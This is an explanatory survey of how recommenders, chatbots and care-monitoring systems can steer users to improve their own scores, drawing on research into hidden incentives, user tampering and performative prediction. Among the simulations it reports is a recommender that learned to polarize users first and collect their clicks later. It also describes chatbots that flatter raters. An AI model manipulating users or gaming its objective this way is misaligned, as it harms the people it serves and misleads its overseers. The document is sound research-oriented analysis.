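# AI systems that steer users toward behavior that keeps the system stable

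## What it means for a system to steer its users

An automated system steers its users when it changes their behavior or preferences in a way that improves its own score. This can happen wherever an operator grades software on numbers that depend on what people do, such as how long they stay, how well the software predicts their behavior, or how rarely they complain. Software can improve these numbers by serving people better or by changing what they want, say or complain about. Most research on software that changes people in this way concerns recommender systems, which choose and order the items each user sees on a social network, video site or online shop. The same concern applies to chatbots, content moderation and the care of people who have limited capacity to object.

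*Using AI in adult social care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) mentions bedroom sensors that listen for disturbances and alert staff. Suppose a care home uses them at night, its managers judge the system by how few disturbances it logs, and the count halves over six months. Staff may be reaching people sooner and treating the pain that used to wake them. Or residents may have stopped calling because nobody came. The log would look the same in both cases. Silence is also poor evidence of comfort. The Department recommends software that assesses pain from facial movements, partly because some people cannot voice their pain or are reluctant to report it.

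### Scores and feedback loops

An optimizer adjusts a system's behavior to raise a numerical score, called its objective. The optimizer can be the system itself or the process that trains it. A training procedure tries variations and keeps those that score higher, so having an objective doesn't imply that the machine wants anything. Many chatbots are scored by human raters who approve or disapprove of their answers, while feeds are scored mostly on clicks, replies and viewing time.

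The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its feed, and the explanatory file that X (2026) released with it gives the objective in one line. For each candidate post, a neural network estimates the probability that a particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, block or mute its author, or report it. The ranking step then adds these up:

score = Σ (weight of action *i* × probability of action *i*)

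Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. If a like had a weight of 1 and a report had a weight of −20, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a report would score 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. If the chance of a report dropped to 0.2%, the same post would score 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 and rank higher. The chance may have dropped because readers stopped minding such posts, or because they decided that reporting is pointless.

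Penalizing a system for complaints can still serve the people who complain. Twitter's earlier published formula also gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed this because users could improve their feeds by marking what they disliked. The penalty becomes a problem when it is easier for the system to stop users from complaining than to fix what they are complaining about.

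Feeds also run in a loop. The system uses a user's reactions to today's feed to rank tomorrow's, so if the feed changes the user, the system then learns from a person it has partly shaped. This is called auto-induced distributional shift. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes a runaway version in which a platform nudges someone toward certain material, consuming it changes their preferences, and they then want more of the same.

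### Engagement, predictability and low disruption

Arguments about steering often conflate objectives that reward different things. Engagement, the amount of use a service gets, is a poor measure of what people value. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* reports that the feed on X drifts further from what users care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behavior.

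Predictability is how accurately a system forecasts what people will do next. It rises when the system's model improves or when people behave more regularly. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a recommender can predict better by making its users more predictable. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) made that concern measurable for Amazon's book recommendations. Its measure, Barrier-to-Exit, is higher the harder a recommender makes it for users to change their preferences.

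A stability objective rewards a system for having few disruptions, such as complaints, alerts, reports or departures. The operator's measures determine what counts as a disruption, and who should define it is disputed. Most technical work concerns engagement and predictability. The case that stability objectives also lead systems to steer users rests partly on analogy. The arithmetic is the same whether clicks raise the score or complaints lower it, but the experiments mostly concern clicks.

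The objectives can conflict. A user who has deleted the app is predictable and files no complaints, but provides no engagement. More practically, material that holds attention can also cause disorder. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues randomly hid toxic posts, meaning rude, disrespectful or hostile ones, from users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. They found that lower exposure reduced the time people spent on the platforms and the advertisements they saw, but also made what they wrote less toxic. An advertising department would therefore have reason to keep posts that a moderation team would want to hide. The conflict is not inevitable, though. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative feed rankings for six months on several platforms, and reports that they reduced polarization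 without reducing engagement.

In care, being predictable can be almost the same as causing little disruption. The Local Government Association's *Dorset Council* describes a pilot in which sensors learn each resident's typical night over two weeks and flag departures from it. A resident with more regular habits therefore sets off fewer flags.

### How steering comes about

Sometimes the operator intends the system to steer users. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) lists money, politics and ego among the possible motives. It also cites a benign case, in which a researcher used a recommender to make users less polarized.

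A system can also learn to steer users without anyone asking it to. A shop's recommender trained to maximize sales may learn to shift customers' preferences in ways that harm them, because doing so increases sales. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that training a system to maximize reward over a long horizon gives it a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. A system trained to maximize only its immediate reward has much less to gain from this, because a single recommendation does little to change a user's preferences.

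Or the change is a side effect that neither the operator nor the training process selected for. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) examines contextual bandits, algorithms that choose an item, observe the reaction and update their estimates. A typical one models the reaction as

reaction = (fixed preferences of the user) · (features of the item) + noise

In this model, recommendations cannot change the user, so the algorithm cannot plan such a change. But real people's preferences do change in response to what they see. Unplanned changes can also happen across a whole population. In the simulations and user experiment of *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), people with more extreme views engaged more actively. A ranking rule that rewarded engagement but contained no preference for extremity therefore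 ranked the items they favored higher, and more moderate users then saw those items and interacted with them too.

Steering that begins as a side effect may later be selected for. Engineers retrain and tune their models and keep the versions that score best. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that this process can push toward long-term manipulative strategies even when each model optimizes only a short-term metric. The same could happen in the care home. Suppose the sensors replace the hourly rounds, and residents who used to speak up when a carer looked in no longer have the chance. If the managers then buy the system for their other homes because the count fell, they have selected for an effect that nobody planned.

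### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Steering may or may not amount to manipulation, a term for which Carroll and colleagues found no agreed definition. They set out four axes on which existing definitions differ.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way when that behavior raises the reward it receives in training. In a causal diagram, the incentive appears as a path from the system's action, through some state of the person, to the reward. In the care home, the path runs from the response to a resident's call, through the resident's willingness to call again, to the count. A system may have an incentive but never act on it because it lacks the necessary data, training or ability.

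Intent is a stricter condition. A system meets it if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects its objective, which doesn't imply that it has a mind. One possible test is to change the effect of the system's actions and see whether it adapts to keep its influence over the person. If a definition leaves out intent, a system that did something covert and harmful once, while trying actions at random, would count as a manipulator.

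Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is attempting to change them. It is hard to measure by asking users, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues, following earlier work, define an action as harmful if the person would have been better off on balance without it. This definition requires a value judgment and a guess about what would otherwise have happened.

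The table places one example from each setting on these axes. The feed example, a viewer who keeps watching because of the time already invested, is theirs. The other two are hypothetical.

| | Feed: a recommender draws a viewer into a long video series | Moderation: a platform shows an author's posts to fewer people after reports, without notice | Care: managers judge a night monitor by its count |
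|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Strong, since viewing time raises the score | Present if reports lower the score | Present if the system can affect whether residents call |
| Intent | Unknown without evidence of planning | The operator's, if staff wrote the rule | Probably none in the software |
| Covertness | The viewer sees the videos but not the reason for their order | High, unless the author can check | The resident may know about the sensor and not about the count |
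| Harm | Depends on whether the viewer would endorse the hours | Disputed: the author loses reach, others may meet less abuse | Grave if silence hides pain, none if people sleep better |

The care column also shows a limit of using covertness to test for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues treat people who know about an influence as persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. A resident who understands exactly what the monitor is for but has no way to refuse it therefore does not count as manipulated, though the resident is no better off for that.

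Influence is not wrong in itself. A collision warning changes a driver's behavior, and if its makers score it on crashes, it meets the literal definition of steering. But the driver hears the warning, knows its purpose and wants the same result, and the score improves only when there are fewer crashes. Software that chooses the order of math exercises to help students learn would be useless if it had no effect on what they believe. Some writers classify all intentional influence as manipulation regardless of harm, a definition that would condemn both the exercises and the feed. Organ donation is a harder case, between these two. Making it the default raises registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone, and one can think the result good and still object that the default bypasses deliberation. The greater concern is quiet steering, which operators do not disclose and people cannot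 easily notice.

### Leaving, complaining and noticing

People have some protection against unwanted steering if they can leave, complain or at least notice it. The settings differ a good deal in how much of this protection people have.

Users of feeds and chatbots can usually leave, though they lose contacts or convenience, and a feed like X's has buttons for complaining. But users mostly cannot notice that they are being steered, because they never see the feed that a different ranking would have produced.

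The difficulty is sharper in moderation, because authors can't appeal a restriction they don't know about. Limiting a post's reach without telling its author is commonly called shadowbanning. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that X began letting users check their content for restrictions in August 2026. This helps authors who think to check, but it does less for readers, who won't notice the absence of a post they never knew about.

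Care residents have the most difficulty leaving, since moving out of a home is a far bigger step than closing an app. The Local Government Association notes that homes in the Dorset pilot had to obtain informed consent, and that residents could withdraw it at any time by turning off the sensors. This gives a real way out to residents who understand the arrangement and can reach the switch, but not much of one to those who lack capacity, the legal ability to make a particular decision for oneself. There is at least a rule about noticing for one group, mental health in-patients. The *Brief guide* from CQC, England's care regulator, rejects covert surveillance as a use of contactless monitoring for them. Complaining is the most awkward of the three, because under a stability objective a resident's call for help also worsens the measured result.

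### What would count as evidence

To show that a system steers its users, one has to show that it caused a change in their behavior, that the change favors the system's score, and that it would not have happened otherwise. A fall in complaints or a change in what people watch is not enough by itself. Causation is hard to establish even with full access to the data. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* observes that when a recommender's predictions improve, the system may have learned about its users, the users may have changed by themselves, or the system may have taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

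A system can change people without benefiting from the change, so the direction of the effect matters. A feed that made its users give up social media would affect them greatly but score poorly on engagement. In the toxicity experiment, which used a randomized comparison, the direction was clear because exposure to toxic posts raised both engagement and the toxicity of what users wrote. The experiment hid posts in users' browsers, so it shows that the content has this effect but not whether a ranking algorithm picks such content because of it.

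Most of the disagreement is about which baseline to compare users against. A person's starting point is a poor baseline because people change anyway, and often for the better, as when a news feed keeps them informed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* instead proposes the "natural" shifts that users would undergo without interference from the system. It trains a model of users on past interactions to predict how they would respond to recommenders that haven't been deployed. But Carroll and colleagues ask what would take the recommender's place. It could be random items, newest posts first, a competitor's system or no platform at all, and each gives a different estimate of how far the system moved someone. The natural shift might also be toward polarization.

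The choice of comparison is simpler for the care home, though managers may not have collected the data. BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* (2026) compares six homes before and after installation, so other changes in those months could also have affected the results. Comparing them with similar homes without sensors would help account for this. Someone would also have to assess the residents' pain and sleep directly, by a method that does not depend on their calling out, to distinguish nights when residents were well from nights when they were only silent.

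## Theory: why an optimizer can gain by changing its users

The gain from changing users is easiest to see in prediction. If *y* is what a person does and *ŷ* is what the system predicted, the error is *y* − *ŷ*. Machine learning normally treats *y* as given and adjusts *ŷ*. But a platform that can influence its users can also shrink the error by bringing *y* closer to *ŷ*, as Shmueli and Tafti (2020) point out in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*.

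In their fictional example, a ride-sharing company wants to sell an insurer risk scores for its drivers, and the two agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the app while driving. The company predicts each driver's use a week ahead for a sample of drivers, then spends the week adjusting their notifications to push their behavior toward the predictions. The insurer is impressed by the accuracy of the predictions. But the company has made some drivers dangerous, as it predicted they would be, and the accuracy may not carry over to drivers outside the sample.

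That company acts deliberately, but most of the theory concerns when an ordinary training procedure would produce similar behavior without anyone choosing it. Theory can show under what conditions an optimizer gains by steering users, but not how often deployed systems meet those conditions.

### Changing who uses a system, or what they want

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that a system causes in the data it receives. Snow is a distributional shift for a crash-prediction model trained in summer, but it isn't auto-induced, because the model didn't cause it.

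A recommender can change its users in two ways. It can change who uses it, as when a news outlet's inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. It can also change what each user wants. People who have seen a false story once tend to find it more believable later, so they may become more interested in similar stories.

An invented example shows how the score can benefit. A video service predicts its users' clicks and is scored on accuracy. It predicts correctly 90% of the time for the 500 users in group A, and 60% of the time for the 500 in group B, whose tastes are more varied. Overall accuracy is

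0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

Then 375 members of group B give up on the service because its recommendations don't suit them. Group B is now 20% of the remaining 625 users, and accuracy is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

Overall accuracy has risen by nine points, although the system predicts nobody better than before. It would also have reached 84% if everyone had stayed and accuracy on group B had risen to 78%, either because engineers improved the model or because group B's tastes had narrowed. Someone who sees only the overall accuracy can't distinguish these cases.

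A business funded by advertising would not want to lose 375 users, and it could remove the perverse gain by counting total correct predictions, which fall from 750 to 525. Counting totals does not solve the problem for complaints. Suppose 1% of group A and 10% of group B complain each month. When the 375 users leave, the complaint rate falls from 5.5% to 2.8%, and total complaints fall from 55 to about 18. Under a stability objective, losing dissatisfied people therefore improves the score whether the operator counts a rate or a total. This extends the argument by analogy, since Krueger and his coauthors wrote about prediction and reward.

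### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

A system that could gain by changing its users won't necessarily do so. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would improve performance. They call it *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behavior more often than chance, and *pursued* if the learner actually shows it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

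In the video service, the incentive to drive group B away exists as soon as group B is harder to predict. If training adjusts the model only according to whether it predicted the latest click correctly, the incentive stays hidden, because who leaves doesn't affect the adjustment. Now suppose the engineers add population-based training, which runs several versions of the model side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A version that happened to lose more of group B will have higher accuracy at the end of the interval, so the procedure copies it. This reveals the incentive, although nobody has changed the objective. The system may still not learn to drive group B away, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which recommendations make people leave, or because other improvements are easier to find.

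Krueger and colleagues showed in small simulations that adding such an outer loop can change a learner's behavior in this way. A team could therefore introduce steering through what looks like a routine improvement to training. Tests that found no steering under the old procedure would be little evidence that the new one doesn't produce it.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) study recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to collect as much reward as possible over a series of actions. They use a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to trace how a recommendation affects the user and, through the user, the reward.

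The simplest diagram has a record of the user's recent clicks (S), a recommendation (A) and a reward (R). The system chooses A₁ based on S₁. The user's response produces a new record, S₂, and R₁ depends on S₂.

This leaves something out. Alice and Bob are students who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable for the user's actual interests, here called U, which the system can't observe. Interests affect the next record of clicks, so an arrow runs from U₁ to S₂. What people read can also change their interests, so another runs from A₁ to U₂. Two kinds of path now lead from a recommendation to a reward:

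A₁ → S₂ → R₁

A₁ → U₂ → S₃ → R₂

On the upper path, which designers want, the system recommends something the user likes and the user clicks. On the lower path, the recommendation changes the user's interests, which affects what the user clicks later, and the system earns a reward from those later clicks.

A path of this kind shows only that the system could affect its reward through the user's interests. If a particular change in those interests would also raise the expected reward, the system has what Kasirzadeh and Evans call an instrumental goal to bring it about, and user tampering is *learnable*. A trained system *exploits* user tampering if its policy, the rule by which it picks recommendations, differs in at least one situation from the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained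 a simulated recommender that exploited user tampering in this sense.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most solutions to reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the function that calculates its reward, don't transfer to recommenders that change their users. Such a recommender leaves its reward function intact and changes the user instead. Several of the solutions also require that the hidden variable, here the user's interests, have no effect on what the system observes. That would mean removing the arrow from interests to clicks, and a recommender with no information about people's interests could not learn to recommend anything.

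One approach that still works in principle is to model a user's preferences at the outset and reward the system for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks that occur. But a user who later became interested in politics without the system's influence would keep getting recommendations based on their old preferences.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of drivers crowding onto the route that an app has forecast to be fastest, which makes the forecast wrong. A prediction can also help make itself true, as when a site displays a video prominently because it expects a visitor to like it, and the visitor watches it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the mathematics of such cases.

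Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people generate once that model is in use. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss, or error, on data D. Ordinary machine learning holds D fixed. Performative prediction instead judges a model on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

This quantity is the performative risk. A model θₛ is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the population that θₛ has produced:

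Risk(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) for every θ

A model θₒ is *performatively optimal* if no other model does better when each is judged on the population it would itself produce:

Risk(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

"Stable" describes the model here and has nothing to do with a stability objective.

Companies can reach a stable model by retraining on fresh data if the loss function is well behaved and people don't react too strongly to changes in the model. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, β how strongly the slope of the loss responds to the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. The engineers then see a model that fits its users and needs little further adjustment, but they can't tell from this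 whether the model changed the users along the way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them.

A stable model can even be the worst one available. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which a system announces a probability *p* that people will do something, and they follow the announcement closely. The true probability is *p* + 0.01 if *p* is at most 0.5, and *p* − 0.01 if it is higher. A system that switches at random between 0.5 and slightly above 0.5 is right on average, and its data give no reason to change it. But its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting. If it announced 0 instead, people would do the thing only 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. Announcing 1 would work equally well. A system optimized purely for accuracy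 would therefore push people to one extreme or the other. Real people seldom follow forecasts this closely, so the example shows only that such a case is possible.

The gain from moving people can be separated from the gain from understanding them. If φ is the model now in use and θ is its proposed replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The part outside the brackets is the new model's error on people as they are now, which ordinary learning reduces. The bracketed part is the change in error caused by changing the population. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this mechanism steering. In the video service, the error on the original users stays at 0.25, while the error on those who remain is 0.16. The sum is 0.25 + (0.16 − 0.25), so the whole improvement comes from the change in the population.

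To apply the same formula to a stability objective, let the loss be 1 if a person complains and 0 if not. The complaints in the existing data have already happened, so Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the same for every replacement model, and any improvement must come from the bracketed part. A system scored only on complaints therefore gains from better predictions only if it uses them to change what people do. It could relieve the pain that makes a care resident call out, or it could discourage the resident from calling, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

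Recent theory also gives a reason not to trust results from existing users. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers predictions that affect an app's current users, its potential users or both. In the worst case, current users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite of what was predicted, so the model looks accurate on the users the company can check. The paper proves limits on how large the resulting error can be, and finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

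### Performative power and the option to leave

How much a firm could gain from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's power as the largest average change in participants' data that any of its available actions would cause:

P = max over actions *f* of the average over users *u* of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

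Here z(u) is a user's data now, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action *f*, E is the expected value, and dist is a distance measure the investigator chooses, such as the difference in daily minutes spent on a certain kind of video. If the firm could change its ranking in three ways, which would alter viewers' daily time by an average of 2, 5 and 9 minutes, its power is 9 minutes, even if it never makes any of those changes. An experiment on a single change therefore gives a lower bound on the firm's power, and researchers have measured power on real platforms this way.

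The measure records the size of a change, not whether it benefits the firm. It includes changes that cancel out across users. If two users swap opinions, a survey shows no overall change, but the measure counts both shifts. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) finds that large individual shifts of this sort can leave a population's overall opinions looking the same as before.

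A system with little power over its users can gain little by steering them. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained in the ordinary way on existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above that of the performatively optimal model, where P is the system's power and L measures how quickly the loss changes with the data. The advantage of steering therefore approaches zero as P does.

They explain the effect of exit options with a model of people who adapt to an algorithm, such as video creators who alter their work to get recommended. Suppose a recommendation is worth 10 to a creator and the best alternative, perhaps another site, is worth 7. The creator will spend at most 3 on adapting, since anything more would make the alternative the better choice. If the alternative improves to 10, the creator won't adapt at all. In general,

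P ≤ 2K × (value of the service − value of the best alternative)

where K converts the cost of adapting into distance. The 2 is there because a new rule can at most move a creator from one end of the tolerable range to the other. With two interchangeable firms in competition, each firm's power falls to zero in a simple version of the model. Personalization works in the opposite direction, because the firm can push each person to that person's own limit.

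Unlike these creators, who know the rule and calculate what they lose under it, viewers whose tastes drift gradually don't weigh the effect on themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model viewers who know that content influences them and consume less in response. They show that such viewers can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions while still getting some benefit from the platform. This protection depends on awareness, so viewers who don't notice the steering lack it.

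A system's score can also improve when users leave. In the video service example, leaving protected the members of group B and raised the system's accuracy. The threat of users leaving is a much weaker restraint on a system whose measured results improve without them than on a firm that loses money when they go.

### Whose preferences should judge the change?

Proving that a system had changed what someone wants would not settle whether the change was bad, because the person may object to it beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a model in which a system's actions can change the standards by which people judge those actions.

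In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. If the system's reward is Bob's rating at each moment, the total over three exposures is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system gains by converting him.

Letting Bob's original preferences decide would protect him in this case. But if he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would have reason to keep him that way, and to pull him back if he later changed his mind. Original preferences can also favor changing a person. Derek, in a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet, and he will then wish it hadn't.

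Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible choices of judge:

| Preferences that judge the system | Argument for them | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards moving people into states that are easier to please |
| Those held at the end | People judge better in hindsight | Approves any change that people come to accept |
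| Those held at the start | Later changes can't justify themselves | Can lock people in, or make them unhappy later |
| Those they would have developed without the system | Leaves room for natural change | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Those held at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Rules influence out directly | Often allows little except inaction |
| Those held now, looking one step ahead | The system can't profit from later changes | Leaves influence that pays immediately |
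| One set chosen as correct | Gives a definite standard | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to hold | No version of the person is worse off than without the system | Often allows only inaction |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come closest to judging each outcome by the preferences the user holds at that moment. Chatbot training that asks people to rate finished answers is closer to judging by the preferences they hold at the end. The paper argues that this helps explain why chatbots flatter people, since an answer that wins over the rater scores well regardless of how it did so.

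More data about Bob would not settle the matter, because the judgment has to come from outside the model. Suppose the story is instead about music lessons that he dreads at first and then comes to love. The numbers can stay the same, but most people would judge the case differently. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either be very cautious, which favors doing nothing, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

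Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape preferences and want designers to govern how this happens. One condition is that people endorse the changes on reflection, but their review of psychology shows that this is hard to check. People hold short-term wants, practical goals, identities and values that can conflict, so a click may satisfy a want and go against a value. The wording of a question also affects the preferences people report, so asking for someone's endorsement can help create it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to whole populations, whose norms shift while AI systems adapt to them.

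The same difficulty would arise in the care home, though none of these papers discuss it. A resident who has learned that calling is useless may sincerely say that nothing is wrong. Judging the system by the resident's present preferences would then favor it and ignore their earlier wish for help.

### Would short-sighted systems be safer?

If steering users lowers reward now but raises it later, one remedy is to make systems myopic, so that they optimize only the immediate reward. A myopic system would leave Bob alone, because converting him reduces reward by 100 now and the gains come afterwards. Krueger and colleagues argue more generally that a shift in the user population can improve only future performance, so a learner that puts no weight on the future has no incentive to cause one. Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse for a simple setting where a person can be in one of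 two states of mind and can't return to the original. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change, causing it becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead.

But some ways of influencing users benefit the system immediately. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait gets a click now but makes the user distrust later recommendations. A myopic system always chooses it, whereas a system with a longer horizon avoids it because of the lost trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. The example also shows that Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering can cover behavior that leaves users better off. A recommender that withholds clickbait to preserve trust exploits user tampering by their test, because it behaves differently from one trained in a world where recommendations don't affect people.

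A myopic system can still have unplanned side effects. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) analyzes a very simple recommender that chooses between two opposing positions and favors whichever has drawn more interest from the user. Although the recommender does no planning, it shifts the user's average opinion from what it would have been if both positions had been shown equally. The shift grows as the recommender favors the more popular position more strongly.

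*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) reaches a related result in a model where users' tastes change in response to what they see. Broadly, any algorithm that eventually sticks to content on the user's side of the spectrum achieves close to the best possible long-run average reward. It can do this while learning very little about what the user originally liked, because the user's tastes come to match the content. Making a system myopic removes one incentive to change users without adding any incentive to preserve their existing tastes.

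Keeping a system myopic is not easy either, because choosing between myopic models by a long-term measure, such as how many users are still active after a month, brings back the long-term incentive.

Myopia also rules out some useful behavior. A system trained to optimize only one step ahead can't learn a strategy that takes ten steps, whether the strategy is to manipulate users or to teach them a difficult idea.

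## Simulations and training experiments

Krueger and colleagues began their 2020 simulations of hidden incentives with two deliberately small problems, which they called unit tests. In each, a learner can improve its score by doing the task well or by changing the conditions it will face later. It passes if it doesn't change those conditions.

### Short-sighted learners

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one number stops the other from varying in the next round, which makes it easy to predict. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error next round. If that variance is 1, the guess lowers the total error over the two rounds, which benefits only a learner whose training takes the next round into account.

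The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point in the current round and loses a full point in the next. Constant cooperation therefore averages 0 points per round and constant defection −0.5, but a learner that optimizes only the current round should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its future conditions.

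Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. They often failed after Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop of population-based training, which copies the best performers in a group over the worst. Failures were more common in large groups and when copying was frequent. A large group is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and copying then spreads its behavior.

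Some learners failed even when the copying took place after every round, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation between a learner's successive actions also contributes. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so its current reward is higher and the outer loop selects it. They tested this with Q-learning, a standard method that continually updates its estimate of each action's value, using no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly saw the reward for cooperating after cooperating (0) and for defecting after defecting (−0.5). Its estimates for the two actions stayed close together, and it never settled on defection. Setting the weight on future rewards to zero therefore doesn't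 guarantee myopic behavior.

Their remedy, context swapping, runs several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that improves its surroundings then benefits the next learner to arrive, so it gains no advantage in the selection. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both tests, although groups of ten with copying after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

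Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news feed. At each step the recommender chooses a type of article for the top position, and a simulated user clicks according to their interests. Showing a type of article always raises the user's interest in it. Types of user who like what they see come back more often, and the others gradually leave. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the user base faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

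The rules of the feed guarantee some shift under any recommender, so the relevant measure is the extra shift at a given level of accuracy. Population-based training produced more shift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and less below that. Finding no steering in a weak recommender is therefore poor evidence about a stronger one trained the same way. Context swapping succeeded in the unit tests but did not work well in the feed.

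### Polarizing first and profiting later

Kasirzadeh and Evans found user tampering in a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking each of the other two kinds. Each right-wing post the recommender shows such a user raises their chance of clicking left-wing posts, up to 75%.

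A made-up example shows how this can increase total clicks. Suppose eight right-wing posts take the user from 40% to the ceiling. Showing each one instead of a left-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks, or 2.4 in total. Fifteen left-wing posts shown afterwards each gain 0.35 expected clicks, or 5.25 in total, for a net gain of 2.85.

The recommender learned a strategy of this kind. It showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mostly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users. Centrists, whom it could not polarize, mostly got the centrist posts they already preferred. The recommender also used this strategy on types of user it had not been trained on.

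For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a crude recommender that picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever has earned the most clicks per post. It collected about as many total clicks as the trained recommender. They take this as a sign that training settled on polarization even though safer policies could earn similar rewards. But the crude recommender also polarizes the user, because its ten random posts include three or four from the opposing side on average. A recommender that never showed opposing posts would have been a better baseline.

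The result also depends on the polarization rule. Kasirzadeh and Evans based it on research in which people exposed to opposing views became more committed to their own, and they describe their version as greatly simplified. If opposing posts made users more moderate instead, this strategy would lose clicks.

### Comparing a feed with a random one

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* trains its user model on logs of what earlier recommenders offered and what users chose. The logs don't record preferences, so the method infers them. It represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers *u* and an item as a list *x*, and takes the product *u · x* as the user's engagement with the item. It assumes that the chance of a user picking an item grows with *e* raised to a multiple of *u · x*. A neural network then learns to predict the preferences that best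 account for each user's next choice.

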